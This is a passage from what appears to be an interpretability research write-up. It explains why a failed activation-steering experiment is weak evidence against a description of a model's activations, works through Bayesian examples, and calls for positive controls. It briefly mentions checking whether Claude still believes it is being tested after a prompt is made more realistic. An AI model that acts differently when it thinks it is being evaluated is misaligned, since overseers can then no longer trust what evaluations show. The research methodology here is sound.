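If steering has no effect, the description may be false, but it may also be correct. The activation may contain the information without the model using it, or the model may use it at another layer or token, as the failed patching on Opus suggests. The reconstructor may not have translated the edit into the right direction, or the vector may have been too weak. The model may also be able to produce the same output in another way.

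Suppose a description has a 50% chance of being true, and that steering would reveal a true description half the time and never appear to confirm a false one. If nothing changes, the chance that the description is true falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

If a description has a 50% chance of being true, and steering would produce the predicted effect 90% of the time if it is true and never if it is false, then a failed steering experiment lowers that chance to about 9%. Repeating the experiment helps only if the failures are independent. If the experiment steers at the wrong layer, for example, a hundred samples will all fail for the same reason.

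A null result therefore needs a positive control, which is a similar edit at the same layer, token and strength that changes a behaviour in the expected way. If steering can turn "rabbit" into "mouse" in one couplet but has no effect on a planned word in another, that is some evidence against the description that names the planned word. If steering works in neither couplet, the method may be at fault, and the result doesn't help settle the dispute. Similarly, if the NLA still refers to a test after the prompt is made more realistic, Claude's belief may not have changed because the new prompt was no more convincing than the old one.
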